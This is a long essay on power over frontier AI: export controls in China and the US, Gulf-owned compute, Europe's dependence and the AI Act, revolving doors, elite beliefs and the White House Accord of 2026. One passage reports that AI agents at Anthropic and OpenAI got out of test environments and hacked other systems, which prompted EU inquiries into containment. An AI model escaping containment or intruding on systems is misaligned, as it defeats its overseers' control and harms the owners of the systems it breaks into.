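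Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of new AI computing power, measured by the chips' rated speed, which they do not always reach. This happened after Washington tightened its controls on the H20 chip and Nvidia's official sales paused. US officials thus did more to protect Huawei's market than most Chinese subsidies could. They also kept Chinese labs short of chips, which is the main reason Chinese officials cannot order a lab to match OpenAI's computing power, even though they can order it to register its model.

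### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The public could comment until 15 November. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register before exporting any of the 23. They must register sales and licences of the technology, as well as any deal that gives a foreigner control of its Chinese owner. This would cover a foreign takeover of a company like Manus if that company were still based in China.

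China's proposed export bans are fairly narrow. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-affiliated newspaper Global Times, lists large models trained on the most sensitive national data, and AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. The ministries would also ban exports of AI technology that generates malicious code by itself. Companies would need a licence to export certain AI chip designs, or tools that help find software flaws, the ability that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad*, an account of a post by a state-media affiliate, adds models of any size trained on "important data".

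Restricted technology counts as an export when it moves from China to another country, according to a spokesperson quoted in *Commerce Ministry Explains the Revised Export Catalogue* (Xie and Huang, 2026). A company exports a restricted model if it installs the model on a foreign customer's servers, but not if it lets foreigners use it through an app, a website or an API. If the company installs the model in its own cloud abroad, it can get a licence automatically.

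On this point the Chinese draft is looser than the US government's June order to Anthropic, which covered foreigners who used models running on American servers. But the Commerce Ministry can require registration in further cases just by issuing a notice, so it may be hard to predict from the text what officials would do in a crisis.

The controls have special rules for published weights. They don't cover technology already in the public domain, and a company that wants to publish restricted technology can get an automatic licence. Even with an automatic licence, officials learn about a release before it becomes irreversible, whereas a lab in the United States can publish its weights without telling anyone. The state-media post reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and received the right to release their models openly and license them overseas (*DeepSeek and MiniMax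 cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, 2026). Neither company immediately confirmed this to Reuters.

Officials had considered a stricter plan. Reuters reported in July that they had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to limit foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). Three months later, the draft did not restrict access over the internet. The ministry says it listened to the main companies before publishing the draft (ifeng, *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Reporters' Questions*, 2026). The companies may have talked officials out of the stricter plan. Officials may equally have wanted foreigners to keep using Chinese models, since customers abroad who depend on them could give China influence.

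The negotiation took place in private, so we cannot tell from it how much the companies can win. In the United States, by contrast, the press reported executives' objections to the May draft order. Dahl's test is much harder to apply in a country where companies rarely oppose officials in public and there are no court records of the arguments they lose.

### States that own the machines

In the Gulf, the state itself owns compute. Abu Dhabi set up the investment company MGX in 2024, with its sovereign fund Mubadala and the AI company G42 as founding partners. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), chairs MGX. In Saudi Arabia, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched the AI company Humain in May 2025 under the kingdom's Public Investment Fund, and he chairs it. Rulers who can pay for data centres with oil money have little reason to fear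 an investment strike at home, so Block's mechanism barely applies to them.

The best-known project is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi. The partners announced in May 2025 that G42 would build it and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it, with the first 200 megawatts expected in 2026. At full size it would have about half the electrical capacity that all of OpenAI's data centres had at the end of 2025. G42 would own the site, but OpenAI, an American lab, would run American models there under OpenAI's rules.

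The Gulf states earn rent from such projects, secure computing capacity close to home and reduce their economies' dependence on oil. Their funds have also bought stakes in the labs. MGX has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, and is an equity partner in the American Stargate project. These stakes are too small to control a lab, but a large investor can still have influence because the lab hopes for more money later. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, acknowledged this danger in a 2025 message to staff that Wired published, but concluded that the company should seek Gulf money anyway.

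The UAE and Saudi Arabia can buy advanced chips from Nvidia and AMD only if the US government licenses the export. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements. Each allowance was well below the 500,000 H100-equivalents that a single Amazon campus in Indiana held for Anthropic, even though a GB300 is far more powerful than an H100.

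According to the White House's summary of the May 2025 agreement, the UAE committed in return to invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. Reuters reported that a preliminary deal would let the country import 500,000 advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, G42 had begun removing Chinese hardware because American suppliers would not otherwise work with it.

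Segal counts the Gulf states, along with the European Union, India, Japan and South Korea, among the middle powers that hope to lead in some part of AI. He doubts whether AI sovereignty, meaning national control of the whole chain from chips to models, is "more than a pipe dream" for them. The Gulf rulers have gone further than most because they can pay for data centres and electricity, but they still need a foreign official to approve their supply of chips.

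### How a home state borrows its companies' reach

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call this kind of leverage "weaponized interdependence". In a 2019 article in *International Security*, they noted that worldwide networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers connect where most others are already connected. A state with legal authority over a hub can collect information that passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect.

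Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries messages between the world's banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012 the European Union made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks, after heavy American pressure. However large its market, a state can do such things only if it has jurisdiction over the company at the hub and its own laws and agencies allow it to give the order.

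Singh and Reuel summarise the idea as the vulnerability of states when transnational corporations control their core platforms. Their summary omits the corporations' home state, which matters most in the 2019 article. When a cloud company has customers in a hundred countries, the government that can give it orders can use that reach without owning any of the company's machines.

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, over the court's investigation of Israeli leaders. An American company that serves a person under sanctions risks heavy penalties. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

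Microsoft gave a different version, saying it had never ceased or suspended its services to the court and had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. Both versions can be true, because one concerns a single man's account and the other concerns the court as a whole. Microsoft's wording does not make clear who switched the account off. Either way, a prosecutor in the Netherlands lost a service because of a decision in Washington that no Dutch or European court had reviewed.

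The case involved email, not frontier AI, but the same companies run the clouds through which many European customers use AI models. It also shows that using a chokepoint can drive customers away. In October 2025 the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government. In April, Microsoft had promised to fight in court any order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. That promise might help a ministry whose whole account is at risk, but it would probably do little for one person on a sanctions list, since the law leaves an American company hardly any choice.

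### The "kill switch" and the view from Europe

In June 2026 Anthropic turned off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Washington's orders. Until then, customers had assumed access to the best models was an ordinary commercial matter, though officials in Europe had warned of a "kill switch" for some time. France's Council for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Affairs, which advises the government, called the episode "the materialization of the kill switch". Tsiporah Fried quotes the council in *Who Governs the Machine?*, a report for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank.

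Those customers had no part in getting access back. According to Tsiporah Fried, the Commerce Department lifted the controls, reportedly after Anthropic agreed to stronger safeguards and to a framework that gives the US government access to future models before release. If so, Anthropic won back its foreign customers' access by making a concession to its own government. Fried's account of the framework warrants some caution because Fried also describes the June executive order as compulsory, although its text makes participation voluntary.

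In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) offers a way to judge how serious such dependence is. Private companies' decisions endanger people's rights most when the service is important, the provider is hard to replace, the decision is opaque and nobody can get it reviewed. In June, the last two conditions clearly held for European customers. The first two varied by customer. A marketing firm could switch to another model the same day, but a bank using Mythos to repair its software had no equal substitute. Marciniak also warns that a choice of several models can hide dependence on one cloud or chip supplier.

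In an interview that Fried cites, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, argued that Europeans who exclude foreign suppliers for political reasons may get an illusion of sovereignty and weaker armed forces. Karp sells software to European governments, so he has an obvious interest in that conclusion. But he is right that a worse model is a disadvantage every day, while a foreign supplier may never cut off service. How much a government should give up to avoid a cut-off depends on how long it could manage without the service.

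Europe has few labs of its own. It produced three notable AI models in 2024, compared with forty in the United States and fifteen in China, by the count Segal uses. The best-known European lab, Mistral in France, raised €1.7 billion in 2025 in a round led by ASML. That was a large sum in Europe, but less than Microsoft earned from OpenAI in a typical month in the year to June 2026.

ASML is also the only hub in the AI supply chain that Europeans control, at least in part. The Commission cannot order ASML to stop exports, because the Dutch government issues the licences. ASML's most advanced machines also contain American technology, which gives the US government some control over their export. After American pressure, the Dutch government has withheld those machines from China since 2019. A European ban on sales to American chipmakers or their suppliers would work slowly, since existing machines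 would keep running, and it would damage Europe's most valuable technology company. In Farrell and Newman's terms, Europe has the hub but lacks a single authority that could use it quickly.

### Law without labs

European officials have legal power over what American labs sell in Europe. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, as The Next Web reported that month. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the European market, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is higher for any company with turnover above €500 million, which includes every leading lab.

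The first serious use of these powers may be close. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission had reportedly asked them how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers think the law does not cover the tests in which these incidents happened, because it exempts research done before a model goes on the market.

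If the European Commission barred a leading model, it would cut off European customers, as the US government did in June, and it has no European model of the same quality to offer them. A fine is easier to impose because the lab pays and customers keep their service. The lab could respond by leaving Europe, but it would lose a very large market. Both sides therefore have strong reasons to settle, and the Commission's best hope is probably to change how labs test and document their models.

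European officials are also open to the kind of pressure that Block described. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, by up to sixteen months. Companies had asked for more time, and European leaders were worried about falling behind in AI. The Commission said the technical standards were not ready. The rules for general-purpose models kept their August 2026 enforcement date, even though they fall mainly on American companies that had complained loudly. So worry about investment may explain the delay, but it did not stop the Commission from acquiring its strongest powers over the labs.

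National and local authorities can also refuse to provide the physical resources that compute needs. Marciniak points to Ireland, where the energy regulator adopted a new policy on connecting data centres after their electricity demand began to affect the whole system. Refusing these resources can keep a hyperscaler from expanding in a country, but it also leaves that country with less domestic compute.

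The table compares who holds each base of power in the four places. It names the main holders and leaves out many smaller ones.

| Place | Who owns the compute | Who decides on release and use | What officials can do | What they depend on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Hyperscalers, SpaceX and specialist cloud companies | The labs, with some say for cloud partners | Cut off foreigners, exclude suppliers, delay releases by request | Private capital, the labs' expertise, chips made in Taiwan |
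| China | Alibaba, Huawei and other companies, with just over 5% of the world total | The labs, after registration for public services | Approve models, guide chip purchases, undo foreign deals, restrict staff travel | Scarce advanced chips, and private companies' skill |
| Gulf states | State-backed companies such as G42 and Humain, beside American cloud companies | Mostly American labs | Direct state money, land and energy | US chip licences and American models |
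| Europe | Mostly American cloud companies, with some public and private European owners | Mostly American labs; Mistral for its own models | Evaluate models, fine providers, restrict market access, refuse permits | American models and clouds, and Washington's restraint |

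## Do the same people hold all three kinds of power?

Hardly anyone has owned frontier compute, run a frontier lab and held public office at the same time. Elon Musk did for about four months in 2025. Far more people have held two of these positions in turn, or have advised a government while investing in AI. Mills thought such moves helped unite the leaders of business, government and the military into one elite. Whether that is true of AI depends on how common these moves are and whether the people who make them then act together.

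### Careers

The Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) names 98 senior Biden administration officials who had moved to AI companies by August. The group, which campaigns against corporate influence in government, searched AI companies for former officials and checked their careers against biographies and government records. It counts venture capital firms, lobbying groups and consultancies with AI clients as AI companies. The list has no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether AI companies hire more former officials than banks or law firms do. The group concedes that some of the 98 may have had little choice, because Musk's cost-cutting team pushed officials out of government in 2025.

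Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* followed 27 former chief AI officers, who oversaw how federal agencies used AI. The job mostly reinforced their existing careers rather than redirecting them. This gives little support to the idea that government service turns officials into industry people, though the sample is small and these officers do not regulate the labs.

More people may move between Congress and defence technology companies. *The defense revolving-door, Silicon Valley edition* (Mecklin, 2026) traces links between the two congressional committees that oversee the military and more than 100 contractors, consultants and lobbyists. The online magazine Responsible Statecraft counts 31 former officials in that report and says moves to Silicon Valley start-ups are becoming more common.

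OpenAI has hired from both American parties and from abroad. Dean Ball, the main drafter of President Trump's AI Action Plan, now heads its Strategic Futures team, according to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Recruits Ex-Newsom, Clinton Adviser for Global Policy Job* (2026) reports that Ann O'Leary, who had worked for the Democrats Hillary Clinton and Gavin Newsom, took over its global policy work in January. The company also recruited George Osborne, a former British finance minister. Rishi Sunak, a former prime minister, advises Anthropic and Microsoft part-time, The Information reported. OpenAI seems to want staff who know whoever is in office, which a company would need whether or not its leaders and the officials belonged to one elite.

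Dan Driscoll joined OpenAI two months after leaving as Secretary of the Army. Rogelberg (2026), in *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, cites a business professor who sees a possible conflict of interest. Driscoll can still call former colleagues, but the job could have influenced his decisions in office only if he was already hoping for it, and outsiders can rarely establish that.

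People who move from industry into government tend to come from companies in related industries rather than from the frontier labs themselves. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* gives several examples from the Trump administration. Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defence, co-founded a private equity firm that invests heavily in Pentagon contractors. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, was an executive at Scale AI, which prepares training data. Michael Obadal, the second-ranking civilian in the Army, came from the weapons maker Anduril. None of them had run a hyperscaler or a frontier lab.

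### Boards and investors

Ties within the industry are much closer. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) mapped the jobs, research collaborations and investments that link people and organisations in frontier AI. The network is small and dense, with OpenAI at the centre because more people have joined or left it than any other organisation. These links can also connect rivals, such as OpenAI and the former employees who founded Anthropic.

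Shared directors connect large American companies far less than they used to. The New Republic's *Whatever Happened to the Power Elite?* cites research by Johan Chu and Gerald Davis showing that in 1974 more than 90 people each sat on the boards of five or more of the 500 largest companies. That number fell to 75 by 1994 and to one by 2012. Mills had treated these directors as an inner circle that could settle disagreements within business, so their disappearance removes part of the mechanism he described.

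American competition law also generally forbids one person to sit on the boards of two competing companies. That rule doesn't apply to investors, so Abu Dhabi's MGX can hold stakes in three competing labs. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, has combined ownership of compute with high office for longer than any American. But American labs still write the rules for their models.

### What the industry's leaders believe

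People who never meet can still act alike if they want the same things. *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra, 2018) reports a February 2017 survey of founders and chief executives listed in Crunchbase, a database of technology companies. Of the 4,245 people approached, 691 responded, and the paper analyses the roughly 600 responses from US citizens and residents. About 75% had supported Clinton for president, and 83% favoured higher taxes on incomes above $1 million. Yet 82% thought it was too hard to fire workers, and 74% wanted unions to have less influence. Their views on regulation were closest to those of Republican donors. No other group in the study combined support for redistribution with such strong opposition to regulation.

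Financial interest explains only part of this pattern. Computer science students at Stanford already held many of the same views, while biology students there did not. If the industry attracts people who distrust regulation, its leaders can oppose the same bill without anyone organising them. But the typical respondent ran a company with about a hundred employees, so the survey is weak evidence about the views of the heads of Google or Amazon.

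*Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians*, a Crooked Timber post by one of the survey's authors, asked whether such people would try to change the Democratic Party from within or leave it. Some of the most prominent did leave. The investor Marc Andreessen backed Clinton in 2016 and Trump in 2024, and Musk was the largest political donor of 2024. These examples don't show that ordinary founders followed them, and the survey's figures on party loyalty are now out of date.

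*A class for itself?* (Brockmann, Drews and Torpey, 2021) examined the 100 richest people in technology on a 2017 Forbes list. Half were American, 17 were Chinese and 94 were men. The researchers compared 49,790 tweets from the 30 who had verified Twitter accounts in English with the same number from a random sample of American users. The billionaires used words related to merit in 4,633 tweets and the other users in 2,267. The researchers also examined 60 charitable foundations and 17 letters from people who had pledged to give away at least half their wealth. They found that technology billionaires often promised to make the world a better place, but no more often than other very rich people.

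The result for merit is weaker than it looks because the list of merit words included "great", one of the billionaires' favourite words, so a tweet praising a new product could count as a statement about merit. A separate list of achievement words gave a similar result, which offers some support, but people promoting a company naturally talk about achievement. Brockmann and colleagues conclude that the tech elite may be a "class for itself", Marx's phrase for a class that is conscious of itself as one, but a shared vocabulary doesn't show that its members act together.

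The closest study of the people who run frontier AI is by Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*. It defines an "AI executive elite" of 19 people by four criteria:

- the chief executives and technology chiefs of the five companies with the largest shares of the generative AI market, which were Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic;
- the managing partners of the ten largest venture capital firms, if the firm had invested in OpenAI or Anthropic;
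- the chief executive and technology chief of Nvidia;
- Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, for their public influence and their involvement in AI.

The criteria leave out officials and everyone in China, so the study can test only whether the companies' leaders and investors think alike. Pérez-Urbina examined 14 texts by seven of the 19, published between 2017 and 2025, for excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems. A sentence that calls technology the main driver of progress adds two points to the total for this doctrine. A sentence that proposes a remedy other than technology adds two points to the total against it. After adjusting for length, each text gets two scores:

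adherence = for − against

balance = smaller of the two totals / (for + against)

A text with 10 points for and 5 against scores 5 on adherence and 0.33 on balance, where 0.5 would be perfectly even.

Andreessen's two essays were extreme and one-sided in favour of the doctrine, while a 2023 text by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, leaned just as clearly against it. Most of the extreme scores in both directions came after the launch of ChatGPT, and five of the seven authors became more favourable to the doctrine over time. Pérez-Urbina warns that two texts by one person may differ because they address different audiences. As sole author, he also chose the codes and weights, so another reader might score the texts differently. Thirteen of the 14 texts mentioned a risk and then went on to justify it, manage it or offer a technical fix. None of the seven argued in these texts that someone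 else should build AI, although they disagree about how dangerous it is.

### Schmidt and Sacks

Eric Schmidt ran Google for a decade and later chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. Its fifteen members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that Schmidt pushed for more military spending on AI, and that critics objected because he was also investing in AI start-ups through his venture capital firm.

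Domhoff's method is to trace what becomes of such a body's proposals. The commission made its largest funding request in its 2021 final report, which called for $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research by 2026. Despite Schmidt's excellent access, the federal government spent only about a tenth of that in fiscal year 2025. The commission also wanted the Netherlands and Japan to join the United States in restricting exports of chipmaking machines. They did so in 2023, though officials had security reasons of their own for those controls.

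David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025. That November, The New York Times reported that he had kept 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. Sacks denied any conflict of interest. He had left that post and was co-chairing the president's science council by the time Trump signed the June 2026 order on frontier models, but the Bulletin reports that he still adjusted and approved the text.

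The weaker order suited Sacks as an AI investor, but it also suited several executives who had objected to the draft, and officials worried about growth might have weakened it without him. Despite his ties to the industry, Sacks did not support every company in it. In October 2025 he publicly accused Anthropic of scaring people to get regulations that would favour the company.

### Musk in government and out

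From January to May 2025 Musk led the Department of Government Efficiency, a team that cut federal staff and spending. His company xAI owned the Colossus data centre and released the Grok models. If holding all three positions gave someone control over other compute owners, deployers and state managers, that control should have been visible in those months.

It gave him considerable power over government agencies. The Financial Times reported that the cuts affected staff at the road-safety regulator who assessed self-driving cars, which Musk's company Tesla was developing. He had little success against OpenAI. The day after Trump announced OpenAI's Stargate project, Musk wrote that its backers did not have the money, but the project went ahead. The Wall Street Journal reported that he later tried to get xAI included in OpenAI's planned data centre in Abu Dhabi and warned that Trump would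 not approve the deal otherwise. Trump approved it without xAI.

Musk left in May, and within a week he and Trump were insulting each other in public. Trump threatened to cancel Musk's companies' contracts. In July the Pentagon still gave xAI, Google and OpenAI agreements as large as Anthropic's. The friendship seems to have mattered less to these decisions about frontier AI than the two men's public closeness suggested, since Musk failed to stop his rival while he and Trump were friends and won a contract soon after they became enemies.

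### Reserve officers and a summit lunch

In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in its reserve: Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Kevin Weil, then at OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, who had left OpenAI. Driscoll, who was running the Army at the time, now works for OpenAI. The commissions bring the companies and the military closer, but these part-time officers do not hold command posts in Mills's sense, because they can advise on what to buy but have no authority to decide it.

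In 2026 the Pentagon gave Andreessen access at a higher level by appointing him to its Defense Policy Board, which gives strategic advice. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Half of new Pentagon advisory board works for military industry*, his firm backs military technology and claims to have raised 18% of all venture capital in the United States in 2025.

On 17 June 2026 the heads of leading American AI companies had lunch with the leaders of the G7 countries in Évian, France, as part of the official programme. In The Fulcrum's *At G7 Meeting, AI Titans Showed Themselves to Be the World’s New “Power Elite”* (2026), the political scientist Austin Sarat quotes a report that the company heads were "seated and treated like heads of nation-states themselves". They proposed an international forum to set standards for testing models. Sarat takes the event as proof that Mills's power elite has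 come into the open.

He leaves out that Anthropic's two newest models were switched off that week because of Washington's order. The lunch showed that heads of government now consider these executives worth consulting, but it did not give the companies a veto over Washington's decisions.

The table sets out which kinds of power some of these people have held.

| Person | Compute | Release and use of models | Public office |
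|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, January to May 2025 | xAI's data centre | xAI's Grok models | Led federal cost-cutting |
| Sheikh Tahnoon | Chairs MGX, which invests in data centres | Small stakes in three labs, no control | National security adviser |
| Eric Schmidt, as commission chair | Large shareholder in Google's parent company | None | Advisory |
| David Sacks, 2025 | Investments in AI companies | None | White House adviser |
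| Kevin Weil, 2025 | None | Senior executive at OpenAI | Part-time reserve officer |

### Feuds and rival political funds

The founders of the leading labs know one another well, and several have fallen out. Musk co-founded OpenAI with Altman in 2015, sued the company in 2024, and offered $97.4 billion for control of it in February 2025, which Altman refused. Musk lost the lawsuit, but xAI had also sued OpenAI and Apple over competition. In February 2026 Altman and Amodei stood side by side at a summit in India but would not join hands for a photograph with the prime minister. Companies can still share interests when their leaders dislike each other. SpaceX rents data centres to Anthropic, and the rent probably matters more to both companies than what their chief executives think of each other.

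Election spending is better evidence, because the donors are paying to defeat one another's candidates. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state AI laws, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers were Andreessen's firm, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards. By then Leading the Future had spent more than $1 million against Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored a state AI safety law. A group linked to Public First Action was spending $450,000 to help him. Meta had put about $65 million into its own funds for state elections.

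These figures come from early in the campaign, but the imbalance between the two sides is large. People within OpenAI are also split. Brockman gave his own money to Leading the Future, while some OpenAI employees back Guardrails Alliance, a political committee that wants stronger regulation. Nearly 1,000 Google employees and about a hundred OpenAI employees also signed a letter supporting Anthropic's two limits on military use.

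In defence, by contrast, the companies mostly spend toward the same goal, which is selling to the Pentagon. Companies competing for the same contracts can still agree that the Pentagon should buy more software, faster. The Bulletin studied nine AI firms with military business and found that their lobbying on defence rose over a decade from about $650,000 to $7.7 million. Between 2022 and 2024, the firms and their employees increased donations to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy by about 60%. The five largest traditional arms companies still spend far more.

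### What personal ties can show

A shared career or a private dinner gives two people a chance to influence each other. As with Miliband's evidence on shared schools, it is hard to know what an official without the tie would have done. Donald Trump Jr. is a partner at an investment firm that backs the start-up Reflection AI, and he led the firm's deal. In 2026 Reflection AI signed an agreement to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks. That looks bad, but Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed too. The family connection may have been unnecessary, or it may have mattered only for a young company with less to offer, and the list of signatories doesn't show which.

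Officials with ties to business do not always favour it. Emil Michael, the under secretary who called Anthropic a "hostile party", had been a senior executive at Uber. Miliband would have expected him to side with owners, yet he helped impose heavy costs on a leading company. A defender of Miliband could answer that Uber is not a frontier lab and that Michael's department gave the business to another AI company. That is a fair answer, but it changes the claim from loyalty between individuals to support for an industry, which is closer to Poulantzas's view.

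Donations are hard to interpret for a similar reason. In a message to staff that leaked in March 2026, Amodei blamed the administration's hostility partly on Anthropic's failure to donate to Trump and contrasted this with Brockman's large gifts. He later apologised for the tone. Brockman and his wife had given $25 million to a fund supporting Trump, but OpenAI had also accepted contract terms that Anthropic refused. Even if the money bought goodwill, it did not prevent the White House from delaying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in June.

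Officials can also help business without knowing anyone in it. If Block is right, an honest official with no investments or friends in the industry could have made the European Commission's proposal to delay the rules on high-risk AI. Banning officials from holding AI shares, though sensible for other reasons, might therefore barely change a government's policy.

### How far does Mills's picture fit?

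Mills's account fits defence procurement best. Investors in military technology hold office in the Pentagon or sit on its advisory board, and their companies sell to the Pentagon. The main difference is that the generals in Mills's account are missing. Civilian appointees decided the dispute with Anthropic, and Sarat notes that no military leaders were at the G7 lunch.

Mills's picture of a power elite fits the heads of the AI labs badly. They share employers, investors and a belief that they should be the ones to build AI, but they sue one another and pay for opposing election campaigns. Mills allowed for quarrels within business, but he thought moderate executives had enough standing to restrain an old guard that wanted to undo the New Deal. Nobody in AI has comparable standing. Even when Musk held all three kinds of power, he could not keep his main competitor out of Abu Dhabi.

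The people who hold these three kinds of power may become a more cohesive group with time. Kabaservice (2026), in *What Silicon Valley can learn from the Eastern Establishment*, borrows a distinction from the sociologist E. Digby Baltzell. An elite consists of people in powerful positions, while an establishment forms when that elite merges with an upper class that has its own schools, clubs and code of conduct. Kabaservice thinks the tech elite lacks such institutions. The industrialists of the late nineteenth century also lacked them at first, and competed viciously. Amory Houghton Jr., who ran the Corning glass company, reportedly refused to hire any "damned college graduates". His son Alanson went to Harvard, became an ambassador and spent his winters at a club with Morgans and Rockefellers. That change took a generation, whereas OpenAI is eleven years old and its founders still run the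 companies they quarrel over.

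## Where do their interests meet, and where do they clash?

Compute owners, deployers and American state managers agree on most measures that would make the AI industry bigger. They fight, mostly within each group, over who may buy the industry's products and how fast it should develop them. Nvidia and Anthropic want opposite rules on chip sales to China, and the White House likewise disagrees with much of Congress about them.

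### Land, electricity and foreign taxes

All three groups want more data centres. Hyperscalers need somewhere to put their chips, labs want more capacity to rent, and federal officials want the growth. On 29 September 2026 President Trump told reporters that data centres were "going to be very popular" and that companies would have to build overseas if local opposition continued (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). In Block's theory, investors never need to make that threat themselves because officials anticipate it, as Trump did here when he passed the warning on to voters.

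Staying ahead of China is another common goal. Trump describes a race with no "second place". The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, promoted American AI exports and rejected global governance of AI at the summit in February. All the G20 countries, including China, have since endorsed a non-binding American text that advises against creating new AI regulators. Light rules abroad suit both a company with customers in a hundred countries and officials who want those customers to use American AI.

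The US government also fights foreign taxes on its technology companies. Canada planned to collect 3% of the revenue that large digital companies earned from Canadian users, with the first payment due on 30 June 2025. Trump broke off trade talks on 27 June, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. His tariff threat against the European Union a year later followed the same pattern. Such taxes fall mainly on advertising, online marketplaces and social media, so Google, Meta and Amazon have a lot to gain from this policy, whereas Anthropic and Nvidia have little. Their silence is weak evidence of a common interest, since they risk nothing by staying silent.

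There is less agreement about state AI laws. OpenAI and Google both asked the federal government in March 2025 to override state rules on frontier models, because a company selling in fifty states would rather follow one law. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws that May. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected. Amodei argued in The New York Times that the ban was too blunt, and Anthropic later endorsed a California law that makes large developers publish their safety plans.

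The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposed ban on state AI laws. Opposition was weaker than that margin suggests, because some senators who had wanted the ban voted against it after a compromise collapsed. Still, the vote was a heavy defeat for large companies with White House allies. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. His order could not cancel those laws by itself, because that takes a judge or Congress.

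### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name comes from an executive order of the same day that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal usage, as described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos came to the lunch where the others agreed on the text, but neither company signed.

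The Accord began as Zuckerberg's idea. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced it to a state dinner for Xi Jinping the week before, where Zuckerberg sat next to the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson. He then spoke to Huang and sent round a draft, and Huang helped gather support, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*. Two of Politico's sources said that administration officials also helped shape the text. The episode closely fits Mills's account of a few people at the top settling matters in private.

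Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes most of the accord. Each company promises controls that monitor what its models can do in areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and that stop them from breaking into other systems. An internal team, then an outside auditor or evaluator, checks that these controls work. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems found.

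The Accord had no timetable until December, when the companies agreed on dates with the government's Super Intelligence Force. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton leads the force, which also includes Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and publish a plan for its technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to hold a first meeting of the board committee by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

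The Accord, which Trump called "morally binding", carries no penalties. The law may still bind the companies a little. Five of the six signatories are publicly traded, so one that announced an audit it had never commissioned could face a claim that it had misled investors. Officials can also punish a lab in other ways, as Anthropic learned in June. One of the Force's vice chairs is Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who called Anthropic a "hostile party" in March.

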